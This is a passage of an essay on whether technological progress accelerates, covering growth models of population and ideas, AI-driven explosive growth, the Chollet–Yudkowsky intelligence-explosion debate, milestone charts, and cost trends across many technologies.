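The value of φ matters for Kremer's history too. If φ is 0 and α is still two-thirds, population's growth rate rises with N^(2/3) instead of N, and growth is still hyperbolic. But if φ is −2, Jones's modern figure, growth is exponential and its rate no longer rises. Kremer estimated φ at 0.4 by combining the long-run record with post-war growth rates. Kremer and Jones can both be right only if ideas became harder to find over time, or if land limited output less than the simple model assumes.

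### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts immediately to better technology. His fuller version limits how fast population can grow. Once technology advances faster than population can grow, incomes rise above subsistence. Beyond a certain income, people choose to have fewer children, so population growth slows because of prosperity rather than famine.

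Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes the older process as a loop: more ideas brought more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. He dates the break in the loop to about 1880, when rising output in the leading economies stopped leading to more births. Income per person in those countries has grown by a roughly steady 2% a year since 1900. (World population kept accelerating until the 1960s because birth rates in poorer countries fell later.)

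Growth continued because rich countries found other ways to increase research. In Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about 20% of US economic growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a larger share of people working in research, and better use of workers' talents. These three sources of growth have limits. If they ran out and population grew by 1% a year, income per person would grow by only 0.3% a year in his model.

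The number of researchers can still grow a lot before it reaches those limits. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people. Tripling the number of researchers would eventually raise income per person by 44%, and multiplying their number by seven, as China, India and other countries develop, would raise it by 91%. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, so rich countries have unused talent as well.

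A shrinking population would be a more serious problem. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, cites United Nations figures from 2019 of 1.8 births per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy. A stable population needs slightly more than two. Jones finds that if the population shrinks by a constant percentage each year, knowledge and living standards approach a ceiling while the number of people falls towards zero. He calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

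The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of further research. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's staffing. Starting from 1% annual growth, Jones calculates that income per person would end up only 60 to 90% above its present level. Even in a model where ideas never get harder to find, it would reach 2.7 times that level. With a constant population, living standards would keep rising forever, though more and more slowly.

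The result assumes that only people produce ideas. Other assumptions can lead to a better outcome. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), for example, includes a case in which technological progress makes up for a falling population.

### How machines could restore it

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop. People tend not to have more children as they grow richer, but they can buy more computers. If AI systems could replace researchers and other workers, more ideas would increase output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Growth accelerated when people were part of such a loop, so Davidson expects that it would accelerate again. He considers growth of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

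Even with a fixed stock of computers, better software could restore part of the loop. Toby Ord of Oxford University, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a version in which AI systems do all the research on AI. Let C be the available computing power and A the efficiency of the software. The amount of AI labour is then C·A, and putting this in place of L gives

A′ = δ·C^λ·A^(λ+φ)

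Growth is hyperbolic if λ + φ is greater than 1. With Jones's figures for the whole economy, the sum is −1, so growth slows down. For computer chips, he puts φ at about 0.8, so with λ at 1 the sum is 1.8, which is enough for hyperbolic growth. Whether AI leads to hyperbolic growth therefore depends on how quickly improvements in AI software become harder to find.

It also depends on how well the systems can divide up the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could hold back the feedback. Such limits would mean a low λ in Jones's equation.

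Ord points out that such a process would be a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the systems need only become cheaper to run, so that more can work at once. The model doesn't include greater intelligence, which could add to the effect.

The loop is stronger if machines also produce the goods, because the economy can then use its output to build more machines. World population never grew by much more than 2% a year, whereas fully automated factories could multiply faster and faster as technology improved. In his review of growth theory, Jones finds that if machines replace people in both research and production, technology becomes infinite in a finite time. If there is a best possible technology, the economy instead reaches it and then grows exponentially by building more machines.

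Automating only part of research has a smaller effect. In another of Jones's models, where people still make all the goods, growth explodes once the automated share of research reaches 1 − φ. If φ is one-third, automating two-thirds of research is enough. If φ is −2, the required share is 300%, so even full automation would not cause an explosion.

Economists disagree about how soon any explosive growth could begin. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which discoveries in one field help researchers in others. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

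Jones and Tonetti (2026) also include the feedback from ideas to automation, but they give more weight to tasks that machines can't yet do. If a process needs every step, the slowest step limits the whole process. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices at enormous speed while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In all of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, explosive growth takes decades to arrive. Full automation leads to infinite income in about two centuries, but growth eventually slows if people must always do some tasks.

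Davidson and colleagues find that an explosion can happen despite slow steps if automation advances fast enough to remove them. Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation in their simulations on its history, in which machines took over tasks gradually, while Davidson and colleagues base it on recent trends in AI.

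## The view that shared knowledge, institutions and energy drive progress

Kremer and Jones treat an idea as something everyone can use once one person has had it. This is true of a spreadsheet program, but each generation must learn again how to make a bone-tipped arrow, and most learners are less skilled at it than their teachers. Some writers therefore argue that progress depends on how well a society preserves and shares its members' knowledge. Others focus on what makes inventions worth using, such as cheap coal. In all these accounts, the ability of the individual brain stays roughly constant.

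### How copying builds up skill or loses it

Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models it as imperfect copying. Everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member, for example the best maker of fishing nets. Most copies are worse than the original. Now and then a lucky mistake or an experiment produces a better net, and the next generation copies that one. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by

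−α + β(ε + ln N)

- α is how far the typical learner falls short of the person copied. It is large for skills that are hard to pick up by watching.
- β is how widely the learners' results vary.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another. It can include neighbouring groups if they meet often.
- ε is a constant, about 0.577, that comes from the Gumbel distribution, the lopsided bell curve Henrich uses for the learners' results.

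On this curve, the best of N people exceeds the group's average by β·ln N, so perfect copying of the best would raise the average by that amount. In practice most learners end up near α below the best, though a few lucky ones pull the average up by β·ε, which leaves an average loss of α − β·ε. The equation is the gain minus this loss. The two are equal when ln N = α/β − ε, so the smallest group that can maintain a skill has

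N = e^(α/β − ε)

members. In a smaller group, skill declines. The table works this out for a hard skill and an easier one, with β set to 1.

| | Hard skill (α = 8) | Easier skill (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group that maintains it | about 1,674 | about 83 |
| Change per generation with 4,000 learners | +0.87 | +3.87 |
| Change per generation with 1,000 learners | −0.52 | +2.48 |

If the group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it keeps improving the easier skill, though more slowly, but begins to lose the hard one. The loss continues until people are using a simpler version that they can copy more accurately. Variation helps in this model because, if all learners make the same mistakes, nobody happens to do better than the rest and give others something better to copy.

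Henrich's main case is Tasmania, whose long isolation Kremer also used as evidence. Henrich estimates that its 4,000 or so inhabitants provided only 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill, because men and women did different work and he excluded children. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People on the Australian mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools disappeared. Stone tools, which are easier to copy, became finer over the same period.

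Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth making in their cool, wet climate. Henrich counters that the hunter-gatherers of Tierra del Fuego lived in a harsher climate on similar food and kept bows, nets and barbed spears. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and the Fuegians stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. Parts of the Tasmanian record are disputed. The fish bones that seem to show a lost fishing tradition may have come from the stomachs of seals, though Henrich says his argument does not depend on fishing.

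Vaesen (2012) points out in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* that Henrich's model makes strong assumptions about how skills vary and how selectively people choose whom to copy. Henrich had tried another bell-shaped curve for the variation in skills and found the same pattern. He had also let people copy their parents part of the time, which slowed the change but did not alter the minimum group size. Field and laboratory tests disagree on whether real groups behave this way.

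The model explains acceleration less well than Kremer's does. A group of constant size gains the same amount of skill in every generation, and a growing group's gain rises only with the logarithm of its size. With 4,000 learners, the hard skill in the table improves by 0.87 per generation. A thousand times as many learners would raise the gain to 7.8, and another thousandfold increase would less than double it. Population growth would therefore produce a much gentler acceleration than the hyperbola Kremer derived, unless something also reduced the losses from copying.

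### Finding, trusting and using what others know

Writing reduces the loss of detail as knowledge passes between people. Heylighen compares a story that neighbours retell, losing details each time, with a written message that they forward unchanged. Books also let people learn from someone they will never meet, so more people can share ideas even if the population doesn't grow. Heylighen expects easier sharing to keep speeding up innovation, and extrapolates a hyperbolic curve to a singularity around 2040.

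The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that access to knowledge explains why the Industrial Revolution lasted. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2005) asks why technological change sped up in the nineteenth century instead of petering out after the first wave of inventions. He argues that craftsmen who only refined and spread existing methods would have run into diminishing returns, and that to go further they needed to know something about why a method worked. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* summarises his distinction between "prescriptive" knowledge, which is guidance on how to make something work, and "propositional" knowledge, which describes the patterns in nature that explain why it works. One of Mokyr's examples is the hot blast, a way of saving fuel in iron furnaces that James Neilson introduced in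 1828. Neilson had learned of the French chemist Gay-Lussac's calculation of how much gases expand when heated, and used laboratory experiments to persuade Scottish ironmasters to try the idea.

Neilson could use Gay-Lussac's result because it was easy to obtain. Mokyr uses the term "access cost" for the cost of acquiring knowledge that somebody else already has. This includes discovering that the knowledge exists, finding its cheapest supplier, acquiring it, and checking that it is reliable. Printing mainly makes acquisition cheaper. Mokyr considers printing "not decisive" on its own, since otherwise the Industrial Revolution might have happened in the sixteenth century.

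In his account, knowledge also became easier to get in other ways during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Publishers gave up Latin, libraries and technical magazines multiplied, and alphabetical order made encyclopedias easy to search. Scientists increasingly published their methods to get credit for being first, and colleagues tried to reproduce the results, so manufacturers could rely on findings they couldn't check themselves. Clubs and societies brought people with scientific and technical knowledge together with manufacturers. Birmingham's Lunar Society included the chemist Joseph Priestley, the engineer James Watt and the manufacturers Matthew Boulton and Josiah Wedgwood. In the French provinces alone, 33 official learned societies had more than 6,400 members over the eighteenth century.

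None of this required people to be more intelligent, or even widely educated. Mokyr thinks that a few thousand people, perhaps a few tens of thousands, advanced the technology of the Industrial Revolution. In one set of records he cites, about two-thirds of the 498 applied scientists and engineers born between 1700 and 1850 had never been to university.

The books' contribution is harder to judge. John Harris, a historian of technology, doubted that they mattered much for skill and workmanship. Mokyr agrees that they counted for less in mining and the metal trades than in chemistry or farming, but argues that Harris looked only for written techniques and overlooked the spread of the principles behind them. Mokyr also concedes that the most famous work of the period, Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie*, contained little or nothing about steam engines or mechanical cotton spinning. Inventors'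 demand for information also encouraged technical publishing, so industrial progress may have caused some of the growth in publications.

Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on the "prerequisites for sustained growth", according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr*. That phrase suggests enabling conditions more than drivers. His critics ask why these conditions appeared in Europe and not in China, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr’s economy of ideas* finds his answer "a little less satisfactory" than the rest of his work.

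If easier access to knowledge raises each researcher's productivity only once, then in Jones's equation it speeds up progress only for a while. Mokyr argues that easy access also lets people combine existing ideas into new ones, so that knowledge grows "at an ever faster rate". In Jones's terms, old discoveries would then help more with new ones, which means a higher φ and possibly a permanent rise in the growth rate. Examples such as Neilson's furnace are consistent with either a temporary or a lasting effect.

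### Coal, wages and the reason to invent

People need a reason to invent as well as access to knowledge. The economic historian Robert Allen argued in 2009 that British inventors had an unusually strong financial incentive. In the eighteenth century, wages in Britain were high by international standards and coal was very cheap near the mines, so replacing workers with machines and fuel saved money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine costs £20 a year to own and does the work of one person. In a country where the worker earns £35 a year and the fuel costs £5, the machine saves £10 a year. In a country where the worker earns £20 and the fuel costs £15, it loses £15 a year. Engineers in the second country could be just as clever and well informed and still have no financial reason to develop the machine.

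Steam power shows how such an advantage could start a longer process. The engines that Thomas Newcomen built from 1712 burned so much coal that they were worth running mainly at coal mines, where they pumped out water so that more coal could be mined. Once these engines were working, engineers could improve them. Early models used roughly 45 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, and the best engines of the late nineteenth century used about two, which was part of the gain in power per ton that Adams had noticed. By then steam was also profitable in countries with expensive coal and low wages. Allen's theory can explain both why the technology began in Britain and why it later spread.

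E. A. Wrigley, a historian of population, gave coal a larger role. In what he called an organic economy, nearly all energy comes from plants. An acre can grow food for people, fodder for horses or wood for furnaces, but not all three, so the supply of land limits growth. Coal removed this limit because it stores energy from plants that grew over millions of years. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal burned in England and Wales around 1850 would have required woodland about one and a half times their total area.

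The coal in Wrigley's account raises the ceiling of an S-shaped growth curve. It is therefore a good explanation of why growth did not stop, but a poorer one of why growth began when it did, because the coal had always been there. Gregory Clark and David Jacks argued in 2007 that coal output could have expanded at any time before 1760, and that having coal reserves added a negligible amount to England's incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

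Critics of Allen have concentrated on wages. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found in 2019 that women who spun yarn by hand earned very little, which makes it harder to see the first spinning machines as a response to expensive labour. Allen disputed their figures. Mokyr objects more generally that explanations based on coal and prices all depend on technological change, so they don't explain why it sped up. Inventors can use prices to judge which machine would be profitable, but they still have to work out how to build it.

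### Intelligence and techne

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a related philosophical distinction between "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", from the Greek word for craft, a more general ability to solve problems, including with the help of technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. An accountant with a spreadsheet can do in a minute what would have taken a medieval merchant weeks, even if the merchant was cleverer.

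Jebari and Lundborg conclude that, because techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, machines that overtake people in techne will probably do so gradually. If people's intelligence ran from 90 to 110, a machine that started at the bottom and gained ten points a year would reach the top in two years. If techne ran from 10 to 1,000, the same machine would need 99 years, which would give organisations time to learn how to control it.

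The result depends on the machine improving at a steady pace. If its score doubled every year, it would go from 10 to 1,000 in less than seven years. A wide human range therefore slows the transition only if techne does not grow explosively, which is the point in dispute.

### Chollet's argument that civilisation is what improves

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, made a similar case in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would have learned a single language with fewer than 5,000 words and never have seen writing. None of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet expects that if this happens, civilisation as a whole will have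 done it, and that an AI system will also be unable to design a better one on its own.

He then argues that the feared loop of self-improvement already exists. Civilisation has long used its tools to make better tools, and he says this has produced only linear progress, a roughly constant amount per period. By his reckoning, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He attributes this to bottlenecks. In a later podcast clip, *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

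In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding cites an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use its chips to design faster chips, so the company is already a kind of self-improving superhuman intelligence, yet its percentage growth has slowed. Vinding adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon be waiting for hardware and energy. In his view, whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the whole economy can.

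In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky objects that Chollet's claim of linear progress is an odd one to make about the past 10,000 years, and that a glance at world output refutes it. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, points to output per person as well, which removes the effect of a larger population. Boaz, in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), agrees with Chollet that individual intelligence gets too much credit, but thinks science has accelerated because, as Chollet says, people use each advance to make the next.

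The two sides partly measure different things. Chollet judges the importance of discoveries, and Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has not sped up, but blames bureaucracy. As with the choice of scale for intelligence, knowledge can grow exponentially while its importance appears to grow linearly. The record of output still refutes Chollet's broader claim that no complex system in the real world can grow exponentially.

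Bottlenecks are a better argument, but they limit the speed-up without ruling it out. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. That would still fit half a century of progress into a year. Work by Thompson and colleagues supports Chollet's view. In 2022 they found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper.

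### Minds that can learn, and machines that can share

Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another but have not built a civilisation. Yudkowsky asks why an argument that rules out machines far more capable than people does not also rule out people far more capable than chimpanzees. One participant in an exchange suggests that culture helps only above a threshold of intelligence. Vinding replies that people also needed hands, vocal cords and an upright walk, and that no single ability marks the threshold.

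Henrich's equation makes this objection precise, because α depends on the learner as well as the skill. If β is 1 and a species learns so badly that α is 20 for some skill, it would need about 270 million learners to avoid losing that skill. Reducing α by 1 has the same effect as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7, so better learners can make up for smaller numbers. Once a species can learn well enough, though, culture can keep improving while brains stay the same.

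For machines, the importance of culture may support the opposite conclusion from Chollet's. Programs could copy skills directly, as Yudkowsky had already argued, and Crivello adds that once one capable AI system exists, its owners can run a million copies. Yudkowsky also cites DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately, whereas a new drug or furnace has to be tested in the physical world.

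Perfect copying is not enough either. If α and β are both zero in Henrich's model, nobody loses skill or improves on the best, so the group's skill stays the same. Progress requires copies that differ and a reliable way to tell which are better.

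## Whether milestone lists and technology trends show a general acceleration

The accounts so far try to explain why technology accelerated, but most of their figures come from coal, population or computing, which leaves open whether technology in general has sped up. To find out, some writers list the turning points of history and check whether they come closer together over time. Others measure many technologies and check whether their rates of improvement rise.

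### How a milestone chart works

A milestone chart uses a list of dated major events, from the first living cells to the computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the number of years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic because linear axes would squeeze all of human history into one corner. If events come faster and faster, the points slope down towards the present.

Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a chart of this kind that combines 15 lists, including those of the astronomer Carl Sagan and the American Museum of Natural History. Nearly all of these lists also appear in an earlier paper by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). Modis pooled 302 dates from 13 lists and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up a separate list of 20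 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same type of curve to both lists. The number of milestones per year at date t is

y = C/(t₀ − t)^β

where t₀ is the date at which the formula goes to infinity.

| List | Events | C | β | R² | t₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
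| Modis, as Kurzweil used it | 27 | 2.054 | 1.003 | 0.9989 | 2029 |
| Panov | 20 | 1.886 | 1.01 | 0.9991 | 2027 |

R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, so both fits look almost perfect. With C near 2 and β near 1, the wait after each milestone is about half the time left until t₀. Each wait is therefore about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit before t₀. Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential, but Korotayev points out that it is hyperbolic.

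### Why the points fall on a line

A high R² means little on these charts, because the two axes are linked. The wait after an event can't be longer than the time between that event and the end of the list. If each wait were a random share, between 10% and 90%, of the time left until t₀, the typical point would miss the line by about a quarter of a power of ten. R² would still be about 0.99, because the chart covers nine powers of ten. In the two real lists, the waits range from about a third to four-fifths of the time left, which is narrow enough to raise R² to 0.999.

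A milestone list that includes fewer events from further back also produces a line when nothing has sped up. A town with exactly one notable event every year for 10,000 years would show such a line if its chronicler, who remembers recent times best, recorded two events for each power of ten years into the past.

| Years ago | Years to next entry |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,000 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 700 |
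| 300 | 200 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 3 | – |

Each wait is about 70% of the event's age, so all the points lie on a straight line. They seem to show history accelerating towards a climax in the chronicler's own time, but a chronicler with the same habits who lived 500 years earlier would have found the climax in their own time too.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has both proposed such a pattern and doubted it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he dates the great breakthroughs in computing to 1623 (the first mechanical calculator), the 1830s (Babbage's programmable machine), the 1930s (the theory of computation and the first working programmable computers) and 1990 (the World Wide Web). The intervals roughly halve, so the next breakthrough was due by 2015 and the series should converge between 2030 and 2040. Deep learning transformed image recognition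 between 2012 and 2015, which could count as a success, but the forecast didn't define success. In the same paper, Schmidhuber asks whether the pattern is a by-product of how people store the past. *2006* (2007) suggests a general rule that people and their history books give equal space to longer periods the further back they go, as the town's chronicler does.

Some features of the real lists come from how people made them. Sagan's list comes from his "cosmic calendar", which fits the history of the universe into one year. On that scale, a day is about 41 million years and a second is about 475 years. His events between 570 and 120 million years ago are almost all 40 million years apart, and those of the last 4,800 years are 400 to 500 years apart. He seems to have filled in one event per day and later one per second. Modis noticed this pattern for the seconds. Sagan's list therefore shows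 no acceleration within recorded history.

Modis's own method has a similar weakness. He sorted the 302 dates into intervals that are wider further back in time. He chose the intervals so that each contained one cluster, and made each cluster a milestone. If the intervals widen by a constant factor, the milestones will be about evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. He says the clusters were already visible when he plotted the dates in other ways.

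Modis also treats the Big Bang, the first protons and the first atoms as one milestone. Physicists place the first protons within a fraction of a second of the Big Bang and the first atoms about 380,000 years later. Listing these events separately would show change slowing down early in the universe's history. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) finds that cosmic development slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang.

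### Whether independent lists agree

Korotayev doubted the lists and had many complaints about their dates and choice of events. He began to take them seriously when two lists, one by Modis in Geneva and one by Panov in Moscow, gave nearly the same equation. Neither man knew of the other's project. They had no source in common, and 18 of the 30 works Panov used were by Russian scientists. At least seven of Modis's milestones have no counterpart in Panov's list. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both.

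This rules out copying, but not a shared habit of remembering recent times in more detail. The lists are also weaker evidence of acceleration because they have similar spacing but mostly different events. If history had about 25 outstanding turning points, two careful people should have picked mostly the same ones. The mismatch is what one would expect if the spacing came from the people making the lists.

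The agreement on 2027 and 2029 is weaker evidence than it appears. Moving t₀ by 50 years changes the time between an event a million years ago and t₀ by only 0.005%, so estimates of t₀ depend almost entirely on the last few entries. Both lists have an event in 1950 and end in the 1990s. In Panov's list, the last interval is 41 years, from 1950 to 1991. Multiplying that by his C of 1.886 gives 77 years, which added to 1950 gives 2027. Panov used another method, in which each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the last, and put t₀ in 2004, a year after he first presented the work.

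Modis's list has a similar problem at its recent end. Eleven of the 12 outside lists left out the twentieth century, and the other, Sagan's, covered it too coarsely to help. Modis therefore added a list of his own, partly to supply twentieth-century dates. His judgement largely determines the recent part of the curve, on which every forecast depends.

### Modis's case that change has passed its peak

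Modis doesn't expect a singularity. He assumes that his milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then I/ΔT, where I is the importance, which is the same for every milestone, and ΔT is that time. This quantity rises steeply over the whole list. To test whether it will keep rising, he plots it against the milestone's number instead of its date, and compares an exponential with the bell-shaped curve that describes the yearly gains of an S-curve. In 2002 he found that the bell-shaped curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and that it peaked around 1990.

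Modis also has a theoretical reason to expect the complexity of human society to rise, peak and then fall. He expects it to follow the same course as cream poured into coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream and coffee are in separate layers and again when they are fully mixed, but it is hardest to describe in between, when the cream forms swirls. He adds that exponential growth in complexity would become absurd, since turning points would be five days apart within 25 years.

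The two curves made very different forecasts, which Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, sets side by side.

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential curve | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

That paper, first published in 2022, reported that none of the five milestones on the exponential curve had appeared. Kurzweil's supporters could nominate the smartphone, deep learning and gene editing, since nobody had set a standard in advance. Even so, the exponential curve predicts an endless run of milestones by the early 2020s, each as important as the printing press, and that did not happen. Korotayev's curve for Modis's list, which puts milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, has also failed so far. Korotayev never expected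 it to hold. He reads t₀ as a sign that the trend must change, as it did for population, and believes the slowdown began decades ago.

The S-curve did better but was also wrong. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years earlier than he had forecast. His revised dates for the last four milestones are 1903, 1949, 1995 and 2023, which are 46, 46 and 28 years apart. The latest gap is the shortest in the series, although the 2002 curve had put the peak around 1990. The new fit moves the peak to roughly 2015 and forecasts the next milestone for 2050–2052. By Modis's dates, the gaps were still getting shorter in 2023, but more slowly than if they had halved each time.

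Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, reports an R² of 0.98 for the bell-shaped curve. This is weak evidence of a peak, because an exponential fits the milestones before the Renaissance just as well, and only about five points remain to show the bend. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* treats the first half of an S-curve as only one possible reading of Modis's 2002 data. Modis (2026) also notes that the world's yearly population increase follows a similar bell about 25 years earlier, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute. That would suit the theory that more people produce more inventions, but two bell-shaped curves can be lined up by choosing the delay freely.

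Modis has taken the memory problem more seriously than most people who use such lists. In 2012 he asked in print whether there might be no acceleration, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what the internet was. He now answers that the greatest events survive in memory, and that his forecasts depend mainly on milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent to have been forgotten. Relying on recent milestones partly protects the forecasts, but it means giving up most of the long record as evidence. It also does not address the opposite error, in which people overrate events from their own lifetimes.

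A much denser list can show a slowdown instead. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted more than 7,000 innovations in a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. This rate peaked in 1873. But innovations per person can fall while the yearly total rises, and the count depends on which innovations the book included.

Measuring a physical quantity avoids having to choose which events count as milestones. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) measured the length of the working, non-repeated part of the genome in major groups of organisms. This length doubled about every 376 million years, which is steady exponential growth over much of the period in which the milestone charts show acceleration. There are signs that the growth sped up slightly, since each doubling took about twice as long in bacteria as in organisms with cell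 nuclei.

Sharov and Gordon then extended the line back to a single pair of DNA letters and arrived at 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. They conclude that life began elsewhere. The simpler explanation is that the growth rate was different in the early period, for which they have no data.

### Dozens of technologies side by side

Kurzweil used technology trends as well as milestones. *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* describes a chapter full of logarithmic plots, which he uses to argue that many technologies, not just computing, follow the same law. But a straight line on such a plot means a constant percentage rate of change. His examples also come largely from information technology, so they can't show what is typical of technology in general.

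Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues made a broader comparison in 2013. They collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment, electronics and a few consumer goods, and tested how well several formulas would have forecast later costs from earlier ones. Two did almost equally well. Moore's law, in its general form, has cost falling by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, has cost c falling by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made, Q, doubles:

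c = a·Q^(−w)

The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If Q grows as e^(g·t), Wright's law becomes

c = a·e^(−w·g·t)

which is Moore's law with an annual rate of w·g. Suppose each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%. If Q doubles every ten years, the cost falls by about 2% a year, and if Q doubles every year, it falls by 20% a year. On this account, a technology's improvement speeds up only if its production grows at a rising percentage rate or each doubling starts to save more. The data cannot show whether making more lowers the cost or a lower cost leads people to buy more.

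Farmer and François Lafond followed this up in 2016 with 66 technologies, setting aside 13 that had not clearly improved. They modeled progress in the other 53 as a constant annual rate plus random shocks that partly carry over into the next year. The model predicted the size of forecasting errors fairly well, which would be surprising if most of the technologies had been speeding up strongly. But most of the series cover only a few decades, so a slow acceleration could go unnoticed.

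The rates vary widely. The cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year, a rate that halves it in about 16 months. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, which halves it in about seven years, and the cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, which halves it in about 34 years. Farmer and other colleagues noted in 2022 that coal, oil and gas cost about as much, after inflation, as they did 140 years earlier.

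Christopher Magee of MIT and colleagues looked at performance instead of cost. In 2016 they found that an exponential curve fitted the record well in all 28 fields they studied, with improvement rates from about 3% to 65% a year. In 2021 Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee extended the work to 1,757 fields that cover 97% of US patents. They predicted each field's rate from patterns in patent citations, without measuring the technologies directly, and estimated that more than 80% of the fields improve by less than 25% a year and that the fastest are concentrated in software and networks.

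Steady exponential improvement is therefore common among the technologies people have tracked, and clear acceleration is rare. These collections probably overstate how general progress is, because people are more likely to track a technology that is improving. Information technology is the best example of lasting acceleration, at least over the twentieth century, as Kurzweil's computing curve and the separate study of storage and transmission both indicate.

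The fall in the cost of DNA sequencing also accelerated, but only for a time. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in 2007, halving about every 19 months. It then halved about every eight months, reaching roughly $1,200 in 2015, as new machines read millions of fragments at once. A curve plotted in 2012 would have shown a clear acceleration, but after 2015 the halving time rose to more than five years, and the cost was still about $500 in 2022.

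### Why computing is unusual

Computing improved so quickly largely because a bit of information has no particular size. A chip can represent the same 0 or 1 with a far smaller transistor, and halving a transistor's length and width fits four into the space of one. Houses and passenger aeroplanes can't shrink like this because they have to hold people.

Travel speed grew quickly for a time and then levelled off. In the 2015 article "Moore's Curse", the energy scientist Vaclav Smil compared the large ocean liners of 1900, which travelled at about 35 kilometres an hour, with the Boeing 707 of 1958, which flew at 885. That is an average gain of 5.6% a year. Airliners today fly at about the same speed as the 707, because air resistance rises sharply near the speed of sound. Concorde flew more than twice as fast, but it burned so much fuel per passenger that few routes could cover its costs, and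 airlines retired it in 2003.

Construction has done worse still, even though builders had access to the same computers as everyone else. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson reported in 2023 that, by official figures, output per worker in American construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. They suspected that faulty price adjustments might explain the fall, but the number of homes built per worker had not improved either.

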